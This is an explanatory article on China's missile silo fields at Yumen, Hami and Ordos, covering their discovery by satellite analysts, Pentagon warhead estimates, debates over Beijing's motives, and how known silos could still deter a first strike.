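# Why China built its missile silo fields, and whether fear of AI-enabled attack had a part in it

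## What was found in 2021, and what is known about the silos now?

In the summer of 2021, researchers using commercial satellite images found that China was building three large groups of missile silos in its northern deserts, near the cities of Yumen, Hami and Ordos. Together the silos can hold about 320 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are land-based missiles with a range above 5,500 kilometres. Until then China had about 20 silos. The Federation of American Scientists, in *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* (2021), called the programme the most extensive silo construction since the United States and the Soviet Union built theirs in the Cold War.

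A silo is a hardened underground tube that has a heavy lid and holds one missile. A silo field is a group of silos a few kilometres apart that share control and support sites. Concrete and earth protect the missile against anything but a close hit, but the silo cannot move, and anyone with satellite images can find it. A mobile launcher is a truck that carries and fires a missile. It is easy to destroy in the open and survives by moving and hiding, so destroying it depends on surveillance, which means finding and tracking targets with satellites, aircraft, signals interception and other sensors.

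Planners judge both kinds of basing by how well they would survive a first strike, an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. Retaliation with the surviving weapons is a second strike. An attack on nuclear weapons and their command system, rather than on cities, is called counterforce. An attacker might carry out part of it using accurate long-range missiles armed with ordinary explosives (conventional precision strike). China's nuclear force was small, so an attacker would have had fewer weapons to find.

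China has kept DF-5 ICBMs in silos since the early 1980s. Their liquid fuel takes a long time to load before launch. According to Kristensen and Korda (2021), China had roughly 100 ICBMs by 2021, about 80 per cent of them on mobile launchers, and analysts had long thought that it stored the warheads apart from the missiles in peacetime. It had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026). Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, a policy known as no first use.

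### The discoveries

The first sign came from Jilantai, a desert training area in Inner Mongolia that belongs to the Rocket Force, the branch of the Chinese military that operates its land-based missiles. In September 2019 Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a non-governmental research group, described new silos under construction there. By early 2021 there were at least 16, according to his FAS report *China's Expanding Missile Training Area* (2021). He spotted new structures in free, low-resolution European satellite images, then bought sharper images to examine them. All but one of the silos looked too small for the DF-5, which suggested they were meant for newer, solid-fuel missiles that need no fuelling before launch. The Pentagon thought in 2020 that China was probably using the site to work out how to operate one such missile, the DF-41, from silos. Kristensen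 expected that "a couple of new silo clusters" might follow elsewhere, and by then work at Yumen had been going on for almost a year.

Decker Eveleth, a former fellow at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) in California, found that field. He had been compiling a list of Rocket Force units with his colleague Jeffrey Lewis, and he recognised the shelters over the building sites because Jilantai had the same ones. Lewis and Eveleth explain in *Chinese ICBM Silos* (2021) that a sharp satellite image covers only about 80 square kilometres, a small fraction of the field. Images from the company Planet covered the whole site. Planet photographs the ground almost daily at a resolution of three metres, which is coarse but good enough to pick out a shelter. Lewis and Eveleth counted 120 silos under construction. Work began in March 2020, but most of it took place after February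 2021.

The Washington Post reported the find on 30 June 2021. Its story included a caution that still applies: the number of missiles meant for the silos was unknown and could be much smaller than the number of silos, since China had built decoys before.

Matt Korda and Kristensen of FAS announced the second field on 26 July. It lies near Hami in eastern Xinjiang, about 380 kilometres north-west of Yumen. Builders had put up 14 domes and prepared 19 more sites, according to The War Zone's *China Increasing Its Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silos By A Factor Of Ten* (2021). The analysts expected about 110 silos in all, which later construction confirmed.

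Roderick Lee of the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, found a third, similar site in Hanggin Banner, a district of Ordos in Inner Mongolia. In *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site*, which the institute published on 12 August, he counted 29 silo sites in free European images, 13 of them under domes. He expected at least 30 to 36, since the Rocket Force usually deploys launchers in sixes or twelves. Kristensen and Korda put the number at about 40 by September, and it has since grown to 90.

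### What marked the sites as silos

None of the researchers could see a missile in the three fields, and in late 2021 FAS was still writing of "suspected" and "apparent" silos. Researchers at first inferred what the sites were from their resemblance to Jilantai, where satellites had photographed the ground before builders covered it. In August 2019, one site at Jilantai had a deep hole six metres wide inside a shallower one of 14 to 15 metres. Other pictures showed curved segments that looked like pieces of silo wall. Builders then put up a shelter over the hole.

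From early 2021 the shelters at Jilantai were inflatable domes like those over indoor tennis courts, each about 4,000 square metres, with an airlock large enough for vehicles. They hid the work and kept out sandstorms and winter cold, which can crack fresh concrete. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* (2021) reported identical domes at Yumen and Hami and round ones at Ordos, and the federation's researchers knew of no other dome complexes on this scale in China. The layout was also consistent with missile silos. Sites stood about three kilometres apart, and trenches at Yumen, presumably for communications cables, ran from each possible launch control centre to ten silos.

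By late 2021 the builders had removed more than 40 of the shelters, at least 29 of them at Yumen. Removing a shelter revealed a hatch on a raised mound of earth, a few small buildings, and an access road with a turn wide enough for a missile transporter, so identifying the sites as missile silos no longer depended on the shelters.

Beijing said almost nothing at first. *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) reports that when the Associated Press asked about Hami, the Foreign Ministry replied on 30 July 2021 that it was not aware of the situation. The state-owned tabloid Global Times wrote that some people in China thought the "silos" might be the foundations of wind turbines. In the same commentary, according to Arise News' *china building second nuclear missiles base analysts say*, the tabloid warned that American pressure would make China feel more urgency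 about strengthening its nuclear deterrent. A reader could take the commentary as a denial or as a justification.

The turbine theory was worth checking because China builds wind farms in these deserts, and from a distance they also form regular patterns. FAS compared the two and found that the turbines at one site stood much closer together than the silos. In sharper images, the turbines were also far smaller and quite different in form. There was some evidence that turbines would also be built between the silos at Yumen, which would not be unusual, since some American missile silos have wind turbines nearby.

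### How many silos there are

The current figures come from the yearly survey by FAS, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*.

| Field | Other names | Construction began | First reported by | Silos | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen, Gansu | Guazhou | March 2020 | CNS, June 2021 | 120 | 1,110 km² |
| Hami, Xinjiang | – | February or March 2021 | FAS, July 2021 | 110 | 1,030 km² |
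| Ordos, Inner Mongolia | Hanggin Banner, Yulin | April or May 2021 | China Aerospace Studies Institute, August 2021 | 90 | 830 km² |

Accounts differ on how many silos are at Yumen and Hami. Bugos and Masterson give Yumen 119, and The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking* (2021) gives Hami 120, which has led some versions to swap the two figures. The counts from the people who found each field are more reliable. Lewis and Eveleth counted 120 at Yumen, and FAS has given 110 for Hami from 2021 to 2026. The total of 320 excludes about 15 training silos at Jilantai and a separate programme in the mountains of central and eastern China, where the Rocket Force is adding 30 DF-5 silos to the 18 it had. Those 30 bring the number of new silos to 350.

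Yumen and Hami each have one perimeter around the whole complex and a nearly perfect triangular grid of silos, while at Ordos every silo has its own fence and the pattern is looser. Hami has a rail transfer point and two underground complexes, both finished by 2023. At Yumen, workers have been tunnelling into a mountain beside the probable headquarters since early 2025. Kristensen and colleagues think such tunnels could store warheads, which need a controlled climate in a desert with floods and extreme heat, but nobody outside China has established that they do. In May 2026, *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, 2026) described a sprawling network of new military sites near the silos. Construction continues at all three fields, and FAS believes they may be some years from full operation.

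### What the Pentagon reports

Outsiders can count the silos in commercial satellite images, but they depend largely on US intelligence to know what is inside them. The main public source is the China Military Power Report, the Pentagon's yearly unclassified report to Congress on China's armed forces. Its warhead figures have changed a lot over six editions.

| Edition | Warheads | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
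| 2020 | low 200s | a doubling within ten years |
| 2021 | – | 700 by 2027, as many as 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2022 | more than 400 | about 1,500 by 2035 |
| 2023 | more than 500 | more than 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2024 | more than 600 | more than 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2025 | low 600s | more than 1,000 by 2030 |

The doubling that the Pentagon expected to take a decade took about two years by its own count. Part of that jump may reflect a low starting estimate, because independent estimates for the same period were higher. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, for instance, put the stockpile at about 350 warheads in 2021. In its latest report, published on 23 December 2025, the Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 600s throughout 2024 and wrote that China was producing warheads more slowly than in earlier years. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

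To pass 1,000 by 2030 from there, China would need to add about 65 to 80 warheads a year, fewer than the roughly 100 a year that the Pentagon reported between 2022 and 2024. That makes the forecast plausible, and Kristensen and colleagues judge that existing stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium could support about 1,000 warheads. They are warier of the method, because they suspect the Pentagon simply extended the growth of 2019 to 2023 in a straight line. Extending the same line to 2035 gives 1,500 warheads, a figure the Pentagon has not repeated since 2022. American forecasts of this kind have been badly wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, a number China has still not reached.

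The Pentagon wrote in the 2024 edition that China had loaded "at least some" missiles into the silos. A year later, it reported that more than 100 silos across the three fields held missiles of the DF-31 class, a family of solid-fuel ICBMs. The Pentagon thinks these missiles are very likely there for an "early warning counterstrike", its term for a Chinese posture similar to launch on warning, in which a country fires back after its sensors detect incoming missiles but before they land.

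### What the silos hold

FAS researchers examined several types of imagery from several companies and saw no widespread loading operations at any of the fields. They could have missed some loading, because filling one silo need not take long and a satellite has to pass at the right moment. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, acknowledges that the Pentagon may be relying on informants or intercepted communications, which commercial satellite imagery could not confirm. The figure of 100 is therefore an intelligence assessment that nobody outside government has been able to check.

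In April and May 2024, more than 30 silos at Yumen disappeared under camouflage covers that were too low for workers to load a missile beneath them. The covers were most likely there to keep out the weather while workers repaired or replaced the silo lids, which requires leaving a silo open for a long time. In January 2024, Bloomberg had reported a US intelligence finding that corruption in the Rocket Force and its suppliers had left silos with lids that did not work well enough for missiles to launch effectively. The Pentagon wrote in its 2024 edition that the corruption inquiry had probably led the Rocket Force to repair the silos, and in 2025 it again cited malfunctioning lids as an example of the effects of corrupt procurement. A silo that looks finished from above may therefore not have been usable, so the date when builders removed its dome is a poor guide to when it could launch a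 missile.

It is now clearer which missile the silos are meant to hold. In 2021 Lewis and Eveleth expected the DF-41, which can carry several warheads. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the military showed a vehicle carrying a canister marked "DF-31BJ". The J probably stands for *jing*, the Chinese word for a well, which the military also uses for silos, and the vehicle may have been a loader. Korda concludes that there is a silo version of the DF-31B, which China had test-fired from a mobile launcher into the Pacific a year before the parade. The Pentagon uses the less specific term "DF-31 class", and the silos could still hold a mixture of missiles.

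The choice of missile for the silos greatly affects the size of the arsenal. FAS estimates that missiles in the DF-31 family carry one warhead each and that the DF-41 carries up to three. If every silo in the three fields held a DF-31, China's whole ICBM force would carry about 600 warheads, compared with just over 400 today. If the silos instead held 320 DF-41s with three warheads each, the fields alone would need 960 warheads.

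Many silos are probably empty for now. In 2025 the Pentagon counted 550 ICBM launchers, including both silos and trucks, but only 400 missiles. FAS counts 475 launchers and thinks just over 300 of them may have missiles. The Pentagon's launcher count is higher perhaps because it includes launchers still under construction. By either count, well over a hundred launchers have no missiles.

In July 2026 FAS estimated the stockpile at about 620 warheads, and Zhang gave the same figure in December. This does not independently confirm the Pentagon's account. Kristensen and colleagues say they can get to more than 600 from the forces they can observe only by assigning as many as 160 warheads to the new silos, so their estimate relies on the intelligence claim that they could not verify. A warhead assigned to a silo is also not necessarily mounted on the missile. FAS believes that China keeps nearly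 all its warheads in storage away from the launchers, except possibly for some on submarines on patrol and on a few land-based missiles during exercises. It adds that the purge of senior Rocket Force officers since 2023 makes Xi Jinping less likely to hand warheads to the military in normal times.

The Chinese government has said little about the silos. Its white paper of November 2025 repeated that it keeps its nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security", without defining the minimum. In July 2026 FAS wrote that Beijing had not denied building the silo fields but had barely acknowledged them. That may have changed since. In September 2026 the Croatian daily Jutarnji list reported, in *FOTO Nakon godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala što drži u silosima* (2026), that China had acknowledged what the silos hold for the first time, after five years of silence. Even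 if the report is correct, an admission that the silos hold missiles would not establish how many of them do.

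## Were the silos a response to American weapons, or to Chinese politics?

Beijing has not explained why it built the silos, so outsiders infer the motive from the weapons themselves, Chinese military writing and a few speeches by Xi Jinping. Most specialists accept that American weapons were part of the reason, but they disagree about whether those weapons were the main cause or whether Xi wanted a bigger arsenal mainly for political reasons.

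### Threats to China's ability to retaliate

China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so it can retaliate only if some of its weapons survive an attack. The United States could threaten that ability by destroying most of China's missiles on the ground and then shooting down the ones China fired back. A missile defence that a full arsenal would overwhelm might be able to stop the few missiles left from a small one.

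Suppose China has 40 missiles that can reach the United States, each with one warhead, and an American strike destroys 90 per cent of them, leaving four. The United States has 44 homeland interceptors and would probably fire several at each warhead, because any one of them might miss. At four per warhead, the interceptors can deal with 11 warheads, which is enough to cover all four survivors. If China has 400 missiles and loses the same share, 40 survive, and 29 warheads face no interceptor. On these assumptions, China would need more than 110 missiles to get even one warhead past a defence that worked perfectly, and in 2021 it had roughly 100 ICBMs. The calculation favours the attacker, since destroying 90 per cent of 400 missiles is much harder than destroying 90 per cent of 40.

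Published estimates from before the buildup also gave China a thin margin. *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program* (Cunningham, 2023) collects several of them. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that 10 to 27 Chinese warheads would survive an American first strike in 2017 if China's forces were on low alert. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar, put the chance that China could retaliate against the continental United States in 2010 at 38 per cent on an ordinary day and 90 per cent on full alert. Chinese experts had long accepted odds like these because they thought the risk of losing even a few cities would deter any American president, so the odds alone do not explain why China stopped tolerating them.

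Conventional precision weapons make the first step easier to order. A president who would not fire nuclear weapons at China might still use accurate conventional missiles against its launchers, radars and command posts, without crossing the nuclear threshold. China would then have to either lose its deterrent piece by piece or break its no-first-use pledge. In the early 2000s some Chinese experts proposed an exception to the pledge for this case, though Cunningham finds no evidence that the leadership accepted it. The worry grew in 2019, when the United States left the treaty that had banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and showed interest in putting such missiles near China. The silo fields lie deep inland, beyond the reach of most American conventional missiles, which is consistent with this concern.

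In *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023) found from Chinese-language sources that Chinese strategists increasingly believed American non-nuclear weapons threatened China's nuclear forces. The strategists also feared that the United States might use a few nuclear weapons in a regional war, because the region's conventional balance was shifting and Washington was developing lower-yield warheads. A security dilemma arises when one country's efforts to protect itself alarm another into arming. The three scholars call this one entangled because conventional weapons on one side can prompt nuclear changes on the other. It also works in reverse, since China relies partly on cyber weapons, electronic warfare and anti-satellite weapons to keep American missile defence from weakening its retaliation. The scholars found little evidence that China's nuclear strategy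 itself had changed. Their sources are good evidence of what Chinese strategists feared, but those who wrote in journals may not have been involved in ordering the silos.

Hui Zhang explains the timing by arguing that China has always sized its force against whichever country its leaders saw as the main adversary. In 1965, when both superpowers looked hostile, planners approved four types of missile, with ranges to reach targets from the Soviet Far East to the continental United States. After the border clashes of 1969, they concentrated on the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, once China could strike back at Soviet cities, its leaders judged the force sufficient, stopped expanding it, and stopped producing material for warheads. That force had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, which was then close to being an ally.

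On Zhang's account, Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011 and found that its deterrent had been built for a different one. Its leaders set the scale of a new force during the military reforms of 2015–16, chiefly because they doubted that the old one would survive American counterforce strikes and get through missile defences. This explains the sudden expansion without supposing that China had new ambitions, because its leaders still wanted a reliable capacity to strike back, which had become harder to maintain. The weakness of this explanation is that the standard doesn't specify how many weapons are enough, so a sufficiently worried planner could use it to justify almost any arsenal.

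### The political case

Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, agrees that American weapons have influenced Chinese thinking, but in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao 2024) he doubts that they were the main driver. He thinks Xi believes that a large arsenal changes how the United States treats China on all issues, by persuading Washington that China's rise is irreversible and that it should accept this.

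Some of the evidence comes from Sun Mingfu, a professor at the Rocket Force Command College, who described a 2012 meeting between Xi and missile force officials. Xi spoke of the role of nuclear weapons in political, diplomatic and military struggles, in that order. He also praised Russia for putting its nuclear forces first even as its economy declined. Zhao also cites a Wall Street Journal report in which a source close to Xi said that an inferior nuclear capability could only lead to more American pressure.

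Earlier Chinese leaders also believed that nuclear weapons had political value. Mao Zedong complained in 1964 that imperialist countries looked down on China because it had only grenades, and Deng Xiaoping said in 1988 that China would not have counted as a major power without the bomb. Yet both men kept the arsenal small, so that belief cannot by itself explain 320 silos. Zhao's explanation is that Xi also expected the United States to become more hostile as China caught up with it. Xi then lifted the limits that earlier leaders had placed on the military's nuclear plans.

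Zhao makes four objections to the view that American weapons drove the buildup. Zhang's evidence meets some of them better than others.

American capabilities improved slowly and fairly openly, while China's response was abrupt. China did not expand its arsenal significantly after Ronald Reagan announced a space-based missile shield in 1983, or after George W. Bush left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. Zhang's history explains 1983 well, since China had built its force to hit Soviet cities and was on good terms with Washington. It explains 2002 less well, because Beijing would have had to watch American defences grow for about another decade before treating the United States as its main adversary. Even where Zhang's explanation works, China first changed its political judgement about who the enemy was, and American weapons then affected how many missiles that judgement required,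 so the two accounts are closer than they first appear.

If interceptors were the main worry, China had cheaper remedies, such as decoys, manoeuvring missiles, or launches from directions that American radars cover poorly. Russia, which shares the worry, developed new delivery systems instead of building hundreds of silos, although Zhao acknowledges that it already had a large arsenal and a treaty limiting it. China built silos and also developed new delivery systems. *China's misunderstood nuclear expansion* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, 2023) reports that in 2021 China tested a glide vehicle that flew 21,600 miles, probably as part of a system that can put a weapon into orbit before it strikes. Zhao also concedes that large numbers of silos may help to prevent a disarming strike, which is half of the threat that Zhang describes. A planner thinking mainly about interceptors would have wanted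 several warheads on each missile, but the DF-31-class missiles reported in the silos probably carry only one. The objection therefore weakens the case for missile defence as the sole cause, but does little to weaken the case for counterforce.

**Surprised experts.** Shortly before the silo fields were discovered, senior Chinese experts, some of them military, were arguing that the country's deterrent was still largely credible and needed only modest improvement. Many have told Zhao privately that they still do not understand the military reason for the buildup. He concludes that the decision must have come from the very top. That is hard to dispute, but the experts' surprise is weaker evidence of why the leadership wanted the silos. Officers had pressed since the 1990s for a wider range of nuclear forces, and in 2018 and 2019 some specialists linked to the Rocket Force's engineering university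 argued for silos alongside mobile launchers. Xi could have turned from arms-control scholars to the Rocket Force for advice and approved the silos for military reasons. Cunningham also quotes a Chinese expert who thought that policy specialists had been "cut out" of internal deliberations, but her source is an article by Zhao, so the quotation does not corroborate him.

After an initial silence, Chinese officials denied any significant expansion and said that China was modernising its arsenal for reasons of "reliability and safety". Zhang's evidence does not explain well why they didn't blame Washington, since Chinese diplomats had already complained publicly in 2020 about the danger that American missiles in Asia would pose to China's nuclear forces. The secrecy is also hard for Zhao to explain, because a government that wanted its arsenal to impress Washington would have little reason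 to hide it. He replies that Beijing expected American intelligence to find the silos anyway, and denied them to deflect pressure and gain time. But a government building silos for purely military reasons would also have wanted time to finish them, so the denial is poor evidence for either side.

### Taiwan, limited strikes and parity

American officials suspect that China has wider aims. The Department of War's latest China Military Power Report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025*, says Beijing "probably increasingly" wants its nuclear weapons to deter or limit outside involvement in a conventional war. The obvious case is an American intervention over Taiwan.

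This could mean two things. In the milder version, a secure arsenal cancels out American nuclear threats and leaves the two sides to fight with conventional weapons, where China has become stronger. China could do this and keep its no-first-use pledge. In the stronger version, the United States stays out because it fears that China would use nuclear weapons first, and the pledge would undermine that threat. The Pentagon notes that China continues to reaffirm the pledge, and warns that the combination raises the risk of unintended escalation.

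The Japan Times (2024) carried a New York Times report on an internal summary of a speech Xi gave to the missile force in December 2012, 19 days after he took power. He told the generals to prepare plans for "military intervention by a powerful enemy" and called their force a pillar of China's status as a great power. The speech supports both the shield and the status explanations, but the force also operated conventional missiles, so it is unclear how much of this concerned nuclear weapons. Cunningham, writing before the New York Times report appeared, doubted the shield explanation because it assumes that conventional war plans shape nuclear ones. Until at least 2019, China had made the two sets of decisions separately, and she found little sign of closer integration since.

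The Pentagon also thinks China is probably pursuing warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, for limited counterstrikes on military targets. It considers the DF-26, a shorter-range missile on a mobile launcher, and a missile carried by bombers best suited to these warheads, and neither goes in the new silos. An interest in limited nuclear war might be evidence about China's wider intentions, but it is not a reason to build 320 silos for ICBMs.

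Claims about parity and first strikes do concern the silos. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider 2026) quotes an American statement that China may reach parity "within the next four or five years". Parity in total warheads looks very unlikely. Fravel and colleagues put China's 2020 arsenal of about 220 warheads at five to six per cent of the American stockpile, so the 1,000 that the Pentagon expects by 2030 would be about a quarter of it. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, argued in 2021 that hundreds of silos would amount to a first-strike capability whatever China intended. Fravel and colleagues reply that Americans who infer motives from weapons tend to project their own strategy onto China. The warhead numbers also count against Kendall's argument, because a country with a quarter of its opponent's warheads could not expect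 to destroy the opponent's arsenal and escape retaliation.

In its white paper of November 2025, China says that its strategy is one of self-defence and that it "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race". It also repeats its no-first-use pledge, which concerns how it would use its weapons and so is compatible with an arsenal of any size. The government's claim to keep only the minimum arsenal is harder to reconcile with a stockpile that has more than doubled since 2019, unless the minimum has risen. Zhang argues that it has, because the adversary changed. Beijing could have made the same argument for the silos, but it says that nothing fundamental has changed.

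### Comparing the explanations with the force

In *Discerning the Drivers of China's Nuclear Force Development*, a study for the US National Defense University, Logan and Saunders (2023) tried to test the explanations systematically. They set out six models of what China might want. For each model, they predicted the forces China would build and other signs, such as how it would react to American policy and who would make the decisions. They then compared these predictions with what was known.

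| Model | What China wants | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Secure second strike | Weapons that survive an attack | Strong |
| Nuclear shield | Freedom to fight a conventional war, as over Taiwan | Strong |
| Great-power status | A force more like those of the United States and Russia | Strong |
| Bureaucratic politics | No single aim; the force results from bargaining between institutions | Weak |
| Theatre deterrence | Options for battlefield nuclear strikes | Among the least |
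| Nuclear superiority | Dominance over other nuclear states | Among the least |

The results count against superiority, but they do not show which of the top three models is best. Logan and Saunders describe the shield as a stronger version of the secure second strike, and all three models predict a larger and more varied force, so counting silos will not distinguish between them. The ranking may also be out of date in one respect. Logan and Saunders wrote that deploying low-yield weapons would mark a significant shift in Chinese thinking, and the Pentagon now believes that China is probably working on them.

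Cunningham is more cautious about what anyone outside China can know. A bigger, readier and more accurate arsenal makes both retaliation and a threat of first use more credible. She accepts that American weapons explain part of the buildup, but it did not grow steadily as Chinese experts' concerns did. China now seems to want the ability to do far more damage in retaliation than it once thought necessary. Nobody outside China has established why Xi raised that requirement, although his approval must have been essential, since the top leader's views have shaped China's nuclear posture more than anything else since 1964. Cunningham also allows that there may be no coherent motive. Silos and bombers that radar can easily detect are neither especially survivable nor ideal for a first strike. The silos make more sense if China means to launch on warning, but she found no clear evidence in 2023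 that it had decided to do so.

### The date of the decision

No document recording the decision has become public, but dates can rule out some causes. Work at Yumen began in March 2020, and the planning must have started well before that. An article by Sun suggests that China was already considering important changes to its nuclear forces by 2014. Xi turned the missile force into a full military service, the Rocket Force, at the end of 2015. In 2016 he visited its headquarters and told it to speed up its development, which Zhao considers a likely milestone in the decision to expand. Zhang also dates the decision on the force's scale to 2015–16. Because Zhao and Zhang disagree about the motive, their agreement on the date is some evidence that it is right.

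| Date | Event | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | The United States leaves the treaty limiting missile defences | 18 years before construction |
| After 2011 | Beijing comes to see the United States as its main adversary, according to Zhang | Before the probable decision |
| 2015–16 | Military reforms and Xi's visit to the Rocket Force | Probable decision on the scale of the force |
| 2018 | A US nuclear policy review calls for more low-yield weapons | After the probable decision, before construction |
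| 2019 | The United States leaves the treaty on intermediate-range missiles | After the probable decision, before construction |
| Late 2020 | A US ship-launched interceptor hits an ICBM-class target | After work began at Yumen, before Hami and Ordos |
| March 2021 | Xi orders the military to "accelerate" its strategic deterrent | As work began at Hami, shortly before Ordos |
| 2025 | The United States announces Golden Dome | About five years after construction began |

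China may have decided how large its force would be without deciding to put it in silos. It was building training silos at Jilantai by 2019, so it was seriously interested in silos by then, but the events of 2018 and 2019 could still have influenced how many it built. Those events probably did not start the expansion, and the collapse in relations with Washington probably did not either. In 2020 China's Ministry of State Security reportedly warned the leadership that the country faced its worst international environment since the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Zhao thinks such fears led Xi to speed up a buildup he had already chosen. Even the order to accelerate came too late to explain why China picked Hami, where work was starting at about the same time.

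Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence with several layers, including interceptors in space (Zhang 2026, *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen*), came much too late to be a cause. Chinese planners may have feared such a system earlier, since a Pentagon review discussed defences in space in 2019, but that review also probably came after China decided to build the silos. Golden Dome matters more for what China does next. Zhang expects the size of the buildup to depend heavily on the missile defences and counterforce weapons that Washington builds. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026, and none of the three countries has been under any agreed limit since.

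## What use are silos whose positions are known?

An attacker would know where every silo is and could destroy it with an accurate nuclear warhead, but the silos could still help deter an attack. The attacker would have to use a large number of warheads, many of which might hit empty silos, and China might launch its missiles before the warheads arrived.

### Using up the attacker's warheads

The silos are far enough apart that an attacker would need at least one warhead for each. Those at Jilantai are 2.2 to 4.4 kilometres apart, so no single nuclear attack can destroy two of them, according to the South China Morning Post's *China is building more underground silos for its ballistic missiles*.

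If the United States aimed two warheads at each of the 320 silos, it would use 640 warheads. If each warhead had an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, the chance of both failing and the silo surviving would be 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a hundred. On average, about three silos would survive. The table shows the average number of survivors under other assumptions.

| Chance that each warhead destroys its silo | One warhead per silo (320 spent) | Two per silo (640 spent) | Three per silo (960 spent) |
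|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 32 | 3 | 0 |
| 80% | 64 | 13 | 3 |
| 70% | 96 | 29 | 9 |

Each further round of warheads destroys far fewer silos. If each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, the first 320 would destroy about 288 silos, the next 320 about 29, and another 320 about three. After 640 warheads, the chance that every silo has been destroyed is only about 4 per cent.

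The result also depends on the assumption that warheads fail independently. Nobody has attacked one of these silos, so an American planner has to estimate how much blast they can take, and a wrong estimate would affect every warhead at once. Suppose the planner thinks all the warheads will succeed or only 80 per cent will, with equal probability. The average is still 90 per cent, but the expected number of survivors doubles to about six, because there is an even chance that 13 silos survive. The first warhead's explosion might also throw the second off course.

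Three missiles with one warhead each would be a weak retaliatory force, and American interceptors might stop them. The silos benefit China mostly because attacking them would use up so many American warheads. The treaty that expired in February 2026 allowed the United States 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. An attack using 640 would take about two-fifths of that number, and the United States also needs warheads to deter Russia. Kristensen and colleagues expect the silos to significantly affect American strike plans, which have typically threatened an enemy's nuclear forces, though they add that the United States need not threaten every silo at once.

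Attacking the silos would use up more warheads than it destroyed only if each silo held few warheads. With one warhead per missile, the United States would use 640 warheads to destroy about 317. If the silos held DF-41s with three warheads each, the same 640 would destroy about 950, and striking first would look more attractive. The single-warhead missiles that the Pentagon reports in the silos are therefore better for discouraging a first strike. The United States could more easily spare the 640 warheads if it put stored warheads back on its missiles, which no treaty now prevents.

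### A shell game

China could also make the attacker use warheads on empty silos. Soon after the discoveries, Vipin Narang, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pointed out that China did not have to fill every silo. "They can move them around," he said of the missiles, as quoted by Bugos and Masterson. The defence website TWZ's *A guide to China's growing long-range nuclear missile arsenal* compares the idea to an American plan from the late 1970s to move 200 missiles, of the type later named Peacekeeper, among 4,600 shelters.

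Unfilled silos could make an adversary expend missiles on decoys, according to *The Maritime Leg of China's Naval Deterrent is Coming of Age*, published by RUSI, a defence institute in London. Suppose China has 100 missiles for its 320 silos, and an attacker can use 200 warheads that each have a 90 per cent chance of success. If the attacker knows which silos are full, it can aim two warheads at each, and on average one missile survives. If it does not know, its best option is to hit 200 silos once each, and on average about 44 missiles survive. With 640 warheads, it could hit every silo twice and leave only one missile on average, but that would take more than six warheads for every missile destroyed.

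The Pentagon's report that more than 100 silos hold missiles is equally consistent with a shell game and an unfinished deployment. According to TWZ, the State Department has said that US intelligence believes every silo will get a missile. If that is right, the empty silos are temporary, though China gets some of the benefit of a shell game until they are filled.

A shell game also depends on hiding the moves. China may be able to hide them from commercial satellites, which have not shown widespread loading. The Pentagon's figure suggests that American intelligence can see more, though it is easier to learn how many silos are full than which ones. Moving missiles regularly would give satellites more chances to detect them, and a missile on a transporter cannot be fired from its silo. A shell game is therefore hard to combine with launching at a few minutes' notice, which is what the Pentagon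 thinks the silos are for.

### Launching before the warheads land

A silo's ability to survive an attack matters much less under launch on warning. Silos suit launch on warning better than trucks do, because control centres can reach them by cable and crews do not have to drive anywhere before launching.

The latest Department of War report describes how the warning would arrive. Chinese infrared satellites in geosynchronous orbit can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of its launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars, which can detect missiles thousands of kilometres away, then check the alert and add detail. China's leaders would then have to decide what to do, send the order, and get the missiles out of the silos.

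An ICBM takes about half an hour to fly from the United States to China, which leaves about 26 minutes after the alert. A warhead covers about seven kilometres a second, so a radar near the silos with a range of 4,000 kilometres would detect it less than ten minutes before impact. Leaders who waited for the radar would have only those minutes to decide and launch. If they acted on the satellite alert alone, they would have more than twice as long, but only one kind of evidence. A missile from a submarine in the western Pacific might arrive in about 15 minutes, leaving around 11 after the alert.

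The Pentagon's evidence that China is preparing for this is mostly equipment and training. The Pentagon thinks China probably launched two more warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025, bringing the likely total to five. In December 2024 the Chinese military fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre into western China, which the Pentagon takes as a sign that China can launch multiple silo-based missiles rapidly. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* notes that the Pentagon had reported a similar test in September 2023.

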